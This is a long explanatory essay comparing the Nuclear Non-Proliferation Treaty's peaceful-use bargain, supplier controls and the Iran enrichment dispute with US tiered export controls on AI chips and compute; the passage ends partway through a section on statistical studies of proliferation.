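# The nuclear peaceful-use bargain as a model for tiered access to AI computing power

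## What is the nuclear peaceful-use bargain, and why compare access to AI chips with it?

The nuclear peaceful-use bargain is the central exchange in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear work. In return, they keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the other parties promise to help them do so. Nearly every state has joined. Nephew and Bowen (2025) count 191 members in *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age*.

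The chips that train and run artificial intelligence raise a related problem. Hospitals and weapons designers can use them equally well, a few firms in a few countries make nearly all of the best ones, and the United States government decides by licence where many of them may go. In January 2025 it published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for that purpose. Some policy writers have looked to the nuclear treaty for a better model, in which states would get chips, computing over a network, or finished AI models if they accepted limits and let someone check that they kept to them. Whether that could work depends partly on what the nuclear bargain was, which diplomats were already arguing about before the treaty took effect.

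### Atoms for Peace

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, while bombs usually need around 90. Enrichment plants raise the share, and a plant that can make reactor fuel can make bomb material if its operators continue enriching. Reactors provide a second source of bomb material, because some of their uranium turns into plutonium as they run. A chemical process called reprocessing separates that plutonium from the spent fuel, and it can then be used in new fuel or in a warhead. So a country with a full civilian fuel industry has much of what it needs to make a weapon, whatever its government intends.

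In *Atoms for Peace*, his 1953 speech to the United Nations General Assembly, President Dwight Eisenhower conceded that the American nuclear monopoly had ended and that the knowledge held by several nations would "eventually be shared by others, possibly all others". He proposed that the leading nuclear governments give part of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity for "power-starved areas". These contributions would also leave less material for bombs. Eisenhower saw another advantage in the plan, which was that work could begin without the mutual suspicion that any attempt at worldwide inspection would cause.

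The fuel bank never took that form, and governments turned to direct aid and trade instead. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, Congress amended the US Atomic Energy Act to permit nuclear assistance abroad. The United States, then the Soviet Union, France and others, supplied research reactors around the world. These ran on weapons-usable highly enriched uranium, though usually in smaller amounts than a bomb needs. The training that came with them taught scientists in many countries how fission works.

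In 1956, governments approved the statute that created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The statute's second article requires the IAEA to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. Nephew and Bowen find that the statute as a whole puts much more weight on promoting peaceful use than on preventing military use.

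### Two classes of state

France and China tested bombs in the early 1960s, and policy makers in many countries expected more states to follow. Since 1958, Ireland had been pressing at the UN for a rule that states with nuclear weapons would not pass them on and states without them would not receive or build them. According to Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, serious negotiation began only in late 1966, when Washington and Moscow settled a dispute over nuclear arrangements in NATO. By August 1967 they had presented identical draft treaties. Other states then bargained for additions.

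The treaty separates the two classes by a date. In the official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA is the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs), a nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia as heir to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Everyone else counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, including any country that has built a bomb since. The main undertakings are these:

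- Article I: nuclear-weapon states will not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and will not help any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states will not receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.
- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states will accept IAEA safeguards, meaning accounting, monitoring and inspection, on their peaceful nuclear activities. No party will export nuclear material or specialised equipment to such a state unless safeguards cover the material.
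- Article IV: all parties keep their right to peaceful nuclear energy and will help one another use it.
- Article VI: all parties will negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

The treaty's obligations are uneven. Article III requires only states without nuclear weapons to open their civilian plants to inspectors, while Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and names no specific measures. Harries writes that India and Sweden both tried to tie non-proliferation to specific steps such as a test ban, and the nuclear powers answered that insisting on this would make a treaty impossible. Sweden gave way, and India stayed out of the treaty.

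### What Article IV gives, and what it leaves to the supplier

The first of Article IV's two paragraphs says that nothing in the treaty "shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Lawyers would call this a savings clause, which grants nothing new. Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, describes the right in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026) as part of every state's existing sovereign power over its own resources, which the treaty recognises and leaves in place. States must exercise the right "in conformity with Articles I and II", so it does not cover a secret programme or one aimed at a weapon.

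In the second paragraph, all parties promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and each has a right to take part in it. Those "in a position to do so" must also contribute to developing peaceful applications, especially in states without nuclear weapons and with regard for "the needs of the developing areas of the world". These are real obligations, but the paragraph doesn't specify any supplier, technology, quantity, price or deadline.

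The drafters intended Article IV's promise of cooperation to be limited. Goodman, drawing on Mohamed Shaker's history of the negotiations, reports that several countries proposed amendments specifying rights to particular nuclear technology and duties to supply fuel, but the conference did not adopt them. The United States told the other delegations that the promise would not override its export laws or compel anyone to sell. At the 2005 Review Conference, one of the meetings held every five years to assess the treaty, the American official Christopher Ford argued in *NPT Article IV* (2005) that the words "fullest possible" imply that cooperation has limits, and that Article IV does not force any party to cooperate with any given state. The United States then had agreements allowing exports of reactors and fuel to 45 NPT parties, while well over a hundred others had none.

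Goodman and Ford both come from the government of a leading supplier, and other delegates read the same words more generously. Sokolski (2025), in *International Nuclear Controls*, quotes the Dutch delegate Henri Eschauzier, who argued in May 1968 that suppliers could not refuse help until someone had "clearly established" that it would go into weapons. That view puts the burden of proof on the supplier, and the rejected amendments weigh heavily against it, at least as a matter of legal duty. A supplier that refused everybody would break the promise to facilitate exchange, but if it refused only one customer, or one machine, the customer could not easily show a breach. The customer could cite the phrase "without discrimination", but it appears in the first paragraph of Article IV, where it applies to a state's own right to develop nuclear energy, and the promise to exchange comes in the second.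 The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, the two technologies that matter most for bombs, and much of the later dispute over Article IV has concerned them.

### What the inspectors do

The IAEA still has both of its original jobs. Its yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. Goodman estimates that this is about 50 per cent more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain. The money supports work such as cancer radiotherapy and sterilising insects that carry disease, but it is small compared with the cost of nuclear power. Builders in South Carolina spent $9 billion on two reactors before abandoning them, according to Nephew and Bowen. States that want reactors get them through agreements between governments and contracts between companies, so the promise in Article IV depends mostly on what individual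 suppliers choose to offer.

The second job is checking, which resembles an audit. A state declares its nuclear material, and its plant operators keep accounts of what comes in, goes out and remains. Inspectors compare these accounts with the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They are looking for diversion, which here means moving material from declared peaceful use to a weapons programme.

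How much inspectors may look at matters a great deal. Before the NPT, safeguards usually applied to the imported item. If a supplier sold a reactor, the IAEA monitored that reactor and its fuel, but the same government could run a home-built plant nearby without any inspection. Article III changed this for treaty members without nuclear weapons by requiring safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state, known as full-scope safeguards. The article's rule for exporters is weaker because it requires safeguards only on the nuclear material concerned. For years, a country outside the treaty could therefore import under the old item-by-item terms. Supplier states, those whose firms control the technology that others want, closed that gap among themselves only later.

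Full-scope safeguards have limits too. Inspectors could verify what a state declared but had much less power to find what it had left out. The IAEA came to see this as a serious weakness, and revelations about Iraq's hidden programme in the early 1990s helped to produce the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more tools for judging whether a declaration is complete. Not every state has accepted it. Even at declared plants, the amount of material measured may not match the records. Sokolski lists a pilot reprocessing plant in Japan where between 59 and 206 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for in 2003. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as its working figure for one bomb. Such a discrepancy may be only measurement error in pipes and tanks, but inspectors cannot rule out theft by checking the accounts alone.

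### A bargain, or something people later called one

Diplomats often describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a "grand bargain" resting on the three pillars of non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use, though neither phrase appears in the treaty. The historian Jonathan Hunt, in *The Nuclear Club*, describes two rival accounts given on 26 April 1968, when a UN committee took up the draft. The US ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, named three major purposes that correspond to the pillars. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told the delegates that the main aim was to close every channel to the bomb. Both powers now lean towards Kuznetsov's version, as Hunt (2020) observes in *The NPT took effect 50 years ago*, while states without nuclear weapons insist on Goldberg's.

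The word "pillars" came later still. Sokolski, who heads a research centre in Washington and wants a stricter reading of Article IV, traces it to Italy's delegate at the 1975 Review Conference. The delegate's three pillars were a balance between the obligations of states with and without nuclear weapons, a balance in security, and a balance in technology. Sokolski would replace today's three pillars with one pillar, non-proliferation, and two struts. The Arms Control Association describes agreement that today's three deserve equal treatment as "widespread but not universal".

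Why states signed the treaty matters to any attempt to copy the arrangement. Harries argues that most governments found the treaty unjust but joined because more nuclear-armed states would have threatened them far more than the injustice did. If so, they gained mainly their neighbours' restraint, and help with reactors was secondary. Hunt, however, finds that Brazil, Mexico and India feared above all for their economic development, and quotes the Indian delegate V. C. Trivedi, who said in 1967 that India could tolerate "a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in peaceful development. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a mix of bargain and coercion, in which the superpowers worked together to force some states to comply and could do so only because most others complied willingly. This seems the most likely of the three accounts, and it suggests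 that civilian help alone would not produce the same result.

The treaty is also under strain. The Review Conference that closed on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement. *A Broken Bargain*, from the British security think tank BASIC, attributes this partly to a split over Iran and more deeply to a sense among states without nuclear weapons that only they are expected to show restraint. In November, Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

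### Chips, compute and model weights

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. These make up most of the computation an AI model does, both when it learns from data and when it answers a question. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, performs about 990 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number. The H100's TPP is therefore about 990 × 16, or 15,800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, set 4,800 as the main threshold above which a chip needs a licence for export to China and a number of other destinations. TPP adds up across chips, so a regulator can also use it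 to cap the total that goes to a company or a country.

This processing power is called compute. Developers use it in bulk in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of connected chips with their power supply and cooling. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. A large data centre is therefore hard to hide, but its customers can be anywhere because they can rent the chips over a network without possessing them, which is called remote access.

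Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original or carrying anything out of the building. Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that plutonium can't be copied and must be physically removed to be stolen.

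The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of reactors ever was. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type. The fast memory beside each processor comes from South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron. Chinese firms, led by Huawei, make rival chips. American export rules cover many foreign-made chips as well, because their production relies on American technology.

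The US government controls exports of AI chips through licences. The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), naming the item, the buyer and the intended use, and other departments, including Defense and State, review the request. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions such as limits on resale. It can also exempt whole categories of buyers in advance. The buyer's government does not have to sign anything and gains no right to further shipments. This resembles the export condition in Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but without an equivalent of the right to peaceful use in Article IV.

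### Access in exchange for what?

An AI version of the peaceful-use bargain would have to supply the missing promise of access that a state could rely on, and settle what the state gives in return. What states give in return was easy to settle in the NPT because the treaty forbids one kind of object, a nuclear explosive device, which nobody can make without kilograms of particular metals that inspectors know how to count. Counting chips shows inspectors where they are, but not whether they are helping to design a drug or a weapon, and governments have not agreed on an AI equivalent of the bomb that everyone else should forgo.

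The comparison comes down to what a state promises in exchange for access and who checks that it keeps the promise. A state might promise not to resell the chips, to guard model weights against theft, to bar certain customers from its data centres, or to train no model above a certain size. The choice matters because a ban on resale mostly protects the supplier's lead, whereas a limit on dangerous models would protect other countries too, though perhaps only if the suppliers also observed it. The IAEA answers to its member states, including the ones it inspects, whereas for now the exporting government and the companies that sell and house the chips are responsible for checks on them.

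## Who decided what peaceful nuclear access meant in practice?

Article IV left suppliers free to choose their customers and set conditions. Over the next fifty years, acting sometimes together and sometimes alone, they used that freedom to write most of the rules that a government buying a reactor faces. Their first joint effort, the Zangger Committee, stayed close to the treaty. Exporting states formed it in 1971 to agree which equipment should trigger safeguards under Article III, and they published a list in 1974. India, which had not joined the treaty, set off a nuclear explosion that same year.

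### A club of suppliers

India tested a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, and India had promised to use both peacefully. It called the test a peaceful explosion. India had never joined the NPT, so it had broken no treaty obligation, and suppliers who wanted to prevent a repeat could not rely on the treaty. In 1975 seven of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting privately in London. The meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members. Because the group was separate from the treaty, it could include France, which sold nuclear plants abroad but did not join the NPT until 1992.

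By 1977 the London group had grown to fifteen members. The guidelines they agreed that year required a government buying listed items to promise not to use them in any explosive, accept IAEA safeguards on them, protect them from theft, and get the same promises from anyone it passed them on to. The suppliers promised only to exercise restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. Each member applies the guidelines through its own export law. They are not a treaty, and the group cannot punish a member that doesn't apply them.

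The United States had wanted to require full-scope safeguards from every customer, but France and West Germany refused. Congress then made the requirement US law in 1978 and applied it to existing deals too. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, but it sent its last shipment in 1980, and France took over the supply. So a customer could avoid one supplier's conditions if another supplier offered easier ones.

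The other suppliers changed their position after inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden programme. At Warsaw in 1992, NSG members agreed not to make new supply agreements with any state outside the five nuclear-weapon states unless it had full-scope safeguards. This closed the gap that Article III had left for exports to states outside the treaty. In 1995, the conference that made the NPT permanent endorsed the condition, so the treaty's members accepted a rule that suppliers had already made. The rule had exceptions, including one for older contracts, and Russia cited a 1988 agreement when it built two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India.

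The NSG made its largest exception in 2008, at Washington's request. India offered to raise the number of its 22 power reactors under safeguards from six to 14, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on testing. On 6 September the NSG, which decides by consensus, exempted India from the 1992 rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had pressed for stricter terms, including an automatic end to trade if India tested again, but they gave way. India kept its weapons, stayed outside the treaty and gained access to the world market in uranium and reactors. Supporters argued that eight uninspected reactors were better than 16. Critics answered that imported uranium for the civilian plants would free India's own for warheads. The Arms Control Association (2026) notes that no US company has sold India a reactor since, despite the promised sales. Pakistan, also outside the treaty, wanted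 similar treatment and did not get it.

Suppliers were meanwhile trying to tighten the rules on enrichment. In 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that they stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have working plants. *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe 2017) reports that the idea never won consensus. In 2011 the NSG agreed on criteria instead. A buyer should belong to the NPT, comply with its safeguards agreement, and have an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, another suitable arrangement with the IAEA. That alternative suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through a joint agency and had declined the Protocol. The criteria, like the rest of the guidelines, are voluntary.

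### What a customer signs with Washington

Before a country can buy an American reactor, Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement between the two governments, known as a 123 agreement, and lists nine conditions for it. A customer without nuclear weapons must have full-scope safeguards. Whatever it receives must stay under safeguards permanently and serve no military purpose. The customer needs American consent before it enriches, reprocesses or passes on the material, and the United States can demand everything back if the customer explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement. The conditions also apply to what the customer makes with American equipment, so they cover spent fuel from an American reactor even if the uranium came from elsewhere.

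The president sends the signed text to Congress with an assessment of the proliferation risk. The agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless both houses pass a resolution against it, which the president can veto. The president may waive one of the nine conditions, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement, as it did for India in 2008. Even with an agreement in force, exporters need licences for individual sales.

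U.S. law does not require a customer to give up enrichment, but Washington can ask it to. In a 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates committed to forgo enrichment and reprocessing and to accept the Additional Protocol, terms that officials began to call the gold standard. The country went on to build the four-reactor Barakah plant with South Korean help, but the project still needed American approval because the Korean design drew on American technology. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, explains that the Emirates may seek to revise its terms if a neighbour obtains more permissive ones from Washington.

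Saudi Arabia has now obtained them. Its energy minister said in 2023 that the kingdom planned to develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", and it refused the Emirati terms through more than a decade of talks. It also had alternatives, because it had invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two power reactors. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August.

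The United States and Saudi Arabia will begin a two-year joint study of enrichment when their nuclear agreement takes effect. If they then agree in writing, a plant in the kingdom could enrich uranium to 5 per cent and, after a further study, to 20 per cent. The agreement does not oblige the United States to supply the technology. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, has said that he sees no near-term reason to bring enrichment to a country without a power reactor. Two letters on how the agreement will work remain confidential. The Wall Street Journal has reported that, if the study goes against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could after ten years enrich uranium by itself or with another partner.

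Saudi Arabia does not have to accept the Additional Protocol. Instead, the IAEA would apply a special bilateral safeguards agreement that allows inspections, normally on 24 hours' notice, at sites where the United States and Saudi Arabia cooperate. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, points out that the agreement might not cover uranium mining or other work the kingdom did alone, and that inspectors seem to have no right to visit a suspected undeclared site. The Protocol was meant to fix that weakness. If the United States does sell enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia, it will also have to explain how the sale meets the NSG's 2011 criteria, perhaps by calling the bilateral agreement a suitable substitute for the Protocol.

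The Saudi agreement permits enrichment in principle, which is less unusual than critics suggest. Menton counts 26 American 123 agreements in force, and only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the gold standard. Leaving out the Additional Protocol is much rarer, as she finds only two existing partners without one, Argentina and Brazil. Washington gained commercially, since Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers", a list that the two governments will draw up and that favours American firms. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, put entry into force later in December. President Trump insists that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though the agreement contains no such term.

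The Emirati and Saudi texts are based on the same treaty article. They differ because of what Washington wanted at the time and how many other sellers each country could turn to. Both Gulf states have since also bargained with Washington over AI chips.

### Does the right include enrichment?

Wendy Sherman, then leading the US side in talks with Iran, told senators in 2013 that Article IV does not address enrichment at all. Ford had given the 2005 Review Conference a weaker version of the American reading, which is easier to defend. He accepted that the treaty leaves open whether a compliant state may develop the whole fuel cycle, but argued that no state has a right to receive any particular technology, and that a state violating the non-proliferation articles cannot invoke Article IV in its defense.

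The best argument for the American position starts from the condition that states exercise the right in conformity with Article II. A centrifuge hall looks much the same whether it is meant for energy or weapons, so other states have to judge intent from conduct. Ford proposed looking for secret facilities, repeated safeguards violations, and programmes that made much more sense for weapons than for energy. Iran's conduct gave other states reason for suspicion. The IAEA confirmed in 2003 that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work, and the agency's board found it in non-compliance two years later. From 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and under the UN Charter such orders prevail over rights in other treaties. By June 2025 Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the level used in power reactors.

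Iran and many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing states, rely on different words in the same sentence of Article IV, which protects "research, production and use" of nuclear energy "without discrimination". They argue that enrichment is part of producing nuclear fuel, and that the treaty bans weapons but not any particular equipment. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium, and other states don't treat this as a breach.

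Much of the best evidence for this reading comes from Washington. Goodman recounts that American diplomats told other governments during the negotiations that the treaty would not prohibit enrichment under safeguards. The Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. These assurances carry unusual weight because the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted the text together. In 2010, the United States and all the other parties agreed in the Review Conference's action plan to respect "each country's choices and decisions" on peaceful nuclear energy, including its fuel-cycle policies.

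Much of the dispute comes from treating two claims as one. Iran claims a freedom to enrich, and the record supports this for a state that is keeping its obligations. The United States denies that anyone is entitled to buy the technology, and the record supports that too. The two governments disagree about a state that has broken the safeguards rules. Iran says its right survived, while the United States says Iran must first restore confidence, with other governments deciding when it has done so. The NPT provides no court to settle the disagreement.

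Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers and the European Union avoided the problem without anyone conceding the legal point. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, after which the others would treat its programme like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting Iranian compliance, and Iran later abandoned the agreement's limits. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began restoring the earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran, which came back into force about a month later. Iran, Russia and China regard the step as void.

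### After the war

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, though violence has flared since. On 18 June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that gave them until 17 August to reach agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they missed the deadline. On 6 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, repeated that his country would talk if the United States either met its seven demands or took steps to build trust, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

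The legal positions have hardly shifted. Washington wants enrichment to end. AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* reported in June that Iran wants any final agreement to recognise its right to enrich and let it keep the uranium it has. At a forum in Doha in early December, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, tried to find a middle position by saying that NPT members may enrich to "three point something percent". Although the remark seemed to favour Iran, its mission in Vienna objected that the treaty sets no limit for peaceful purposes, citing 20 per cent for medical isotopes and higher levels for ship propulsion. Analysts quoted in Dominican Republic Post's *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, think Guterres had in mind the limit in the 2015 nuclear deal.

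Iran is right about the text, but the physics explains why the other side still wants a numerical limit. Most of the effort in enrichment goes into the early stages, when operators must remove the most uranium-238. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes well over half the work needed to reach 90 per cent, and enriching it to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths.

The same dispute helped prevent agreement at the 2026 Review Conference. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft outcome from 13 pages to eight to try to reach agreement. Paragraph 15 of the last version included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning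 the attacks on its safeguarded sites. Viet never put the text to a decision.

In the closing session, the American delegate said that Iran had held the treaty's members "hostage". Iran's delegate accused the attackers of using the conference to distort the facts, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The five nuclear-weapon states were also an obstacle, having worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, and Viet acknowledged difficulties in more than one section. The parties will not hold another Review Conference until 2031. The governments directly involved are left to decide what rights a state keeps after it violates safeguards, or after another state bombs its inspected plants.

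### Fuel without the factory

Suppliers have also tried to make enrichment unnecessary, arguing that a country that could always buy fuel would have no economic reason to build a plant. Bush's 2004 proposal included a promise of reliable fuel for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, but some governments suspected a scheme to deprive them of their rights.

The IAEA's fuel bank avoids that objection because a buyer does not have to renounce anything. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, if governments gave $100 million more, and they did. The bank opened in 2017 at a metals plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, and received its uranium in late 2019. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for one full load of a large power reactor. A state may buy some if its supply has stopped for reasons other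 than ordinary commercial ones and it cannot find a replacement. It must also have full-scope safeguards, and the IAEA must have no unresolved concern about diversion there. The state pays the market price, and the IAEA uses the money to refill the stock.

No country is known to have drawn on the bank. That may only be because the market works, as the bank's founders hoped, so the bank remains untested in a crisis. One reactor load would not go far in a country with several reactors. The bank also stores uranium in the form that enrichment plants produce, so a buyer still has to find a company to make it into fuel assemblies for its particular reactor, and a hostile supplier might prevent that. Russia keeps a similar reserve of about 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia, which also appears to be unused.

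Contracts to return spent fuel have been used far more. The seller supplies reactor fuel and later takes it back, which spares the customer a waste problem and removes the plutonium from its territory. The Soviet Union did this for reactors it built in Eastern Europe and Finland, and Finnish spent fuel went to Russia until 1996. Russia signed a similar agreement for Iran's Bushehr reactor in 2005 and has offered to take back fuel from newer customers such as Bangladesh. Lifetime fuel contracts are also good business for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. American companies cannot make the same offer because the United States has no permanent disposal site for its own power-reactor waste, though it has taken back fuel from foreign research reactors.

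These contracts bind only the parties to them, and a customer depends on the seller for as long as the reactor runs. Before its 1979 revolution, Iran lent $1 billion to a French-led enrichment project and bought an indirect share in the plant, but it never received the uranium it expected. Russia withheld the first fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor during 2007 in a dispute over payments, while the Security Council was imposing sanctions, and delivered it that December. American officials cite the Russian supply as proof that Iran does not need its own centrifuges, while Iranian officials cite the French project as proof that it does.

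### The complaint of unequal treatment

Non-aligned governments have objected to the suppliers' rules for decades in nearly the same words. At their 2003 summit in Kuala Lumpur they noted with concern that "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" persisted, and asked for control arrangements that all states could join. China put the phrase into a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2021. Saudi Arabia argues that gold-standard terms treat members of the same treaty unequally, according to *What to Know About the US Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026), a briefing by the advocacy group J Street.

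The complaint extends to disarmament, because the states that set conditions for others include those that promised to negotiate away their own arsenals. At the 2026 conference, Iran called the refusal of the United States, Britain, France and their allies to eliminate nuclear weapons "a manifest violation of their obligations". Governments with no stake in defending Iran were also dissatisfied. Ireland, speaking for a group that includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said afterwards that "we would have expected to see more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States".

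Suppliers reply that controls make trade possible, because exporters sell more readily when they trust buyers not to use the goods to make weapons. Goodman sees little evidence that export controls have infringed developing countries' rights, and notes that nuclear power has spread from six countries in 1968 to more than 30. Ford told the 2005 conference that over 170 parties had already decided enrichment and reprocessing were costly and unnecessary, and that compliant states "would face no real or imagined discrimination" under Bush's plan.

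For most countries this is a good answer, since they wanted medical equipment or a reactor and never planned to build centrifuges. It is a weaker answer to whether the rules were fair. Bush's plan would have let states with enrichment plants keep them while closing the market to everyone else, much as the NPT had done with weapons. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India, which had never signed the NPT, from the full inspection they required of every NPT member without nuclear weapons.

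## Did civilian nuclear help buy restraint or spread the means to build bombs?

Officials who sold reactors abroad believed that a reactor, trained physicists and imported uranium would make it easier for a country to build a bomb, but would also give it more to lose by trying. Governments acted on both beliefs, selling reactors to gain influence and then watching the buyers. A well-known case supports each belief, and Canada supplied a research reactor in both cases.

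### Canadian reactors in India and Taiwan

In 1956 Canada agreed, as development aid, to build the research reactor that later supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 test. The reactor, CIRUS, used American heavy water. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so India could make its own fuel without relying on another country's enrichment plant. Such reactors also produce plutonium well. When CIRUS started up in 1960, neither Canada nor the United States asked for inspections, and both accepted a promise of peaceful use. India then built a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, to extract plutonium from the spent fuel.

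India maintained that a peaceful explosion kept the promise. This was more plausible at the time than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers had hoped to dig canals and mines with nuclear explosives, and Article V of the NPT offers states without nuclear weapons a share in any benefits of such explosions. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, notes that nobody ever applied, because cleaning up the radioactive debris would have cost more than using ordinary explosives. Canada had rejected India's reading before the test. In 1971 its prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that an explosion using Canadian-supplied material would make Canada reassess its cooperation.

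India went ahead. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and most other suppliers stopped selling controlled civilian goods to India. CIRUS kept running until 2010. The cut-off harmed India's power stations more than its weapons work, which by then needed little from abroad.

Canada also supplied Taiwan's heavy-water research reactor, whose design was close to that of CIRUS. When the reactor began operating in 1973, Taiwan already had a secret weapons programme, as did South Korea. Both governments faced a hostile neighbour and doubted how long American protection would last. But they were also starting to build nuclear power stations that depended on enriched uranium from the United States.

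The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that this dependence helped to stop them. Taiwan imported over 80 per cent of its energy, mostly oil. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said they had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon provide half of the island's electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. The account of that meeting comes from a master's thesis. South Korea had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to cut off its nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to block its purchase of power reactors unless it gave up the plant. South Korea cancelled the deal in 1976.

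Miller dates the end of both weapons programmes to the late 1970s. In Taiwan some of the work resumed in the 1980s, and the research reactor closed only in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States. It is also hard to say how much the fuel mattered, because Washington also threatened to withdraw its military protection and aid, which was probably the greater danger for governments facing China and North Korea. Miller accepts that allies are easy cases for the argument because they are the most likely to yield to American pressure.

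### Counting agreements and reactors

Political scientists have tried to get beyond single cases by comparing many countries over time. Their data usually have one row for each country in each year, such as Brazil in 1975, with columns for whether the country was receiving nuclear help, how industrialised it was, whether it had dangerous neighbours, and whether it was trying to build a bomb. The researchers then look for conditions that tend to come before a weapons programme. They have few programmes to study. The list Miller uses, compiled by Christopher Way, has seventeen states that sought a bomb between 1954 and 2009, and historians still argue about whether Argentina should be on it.

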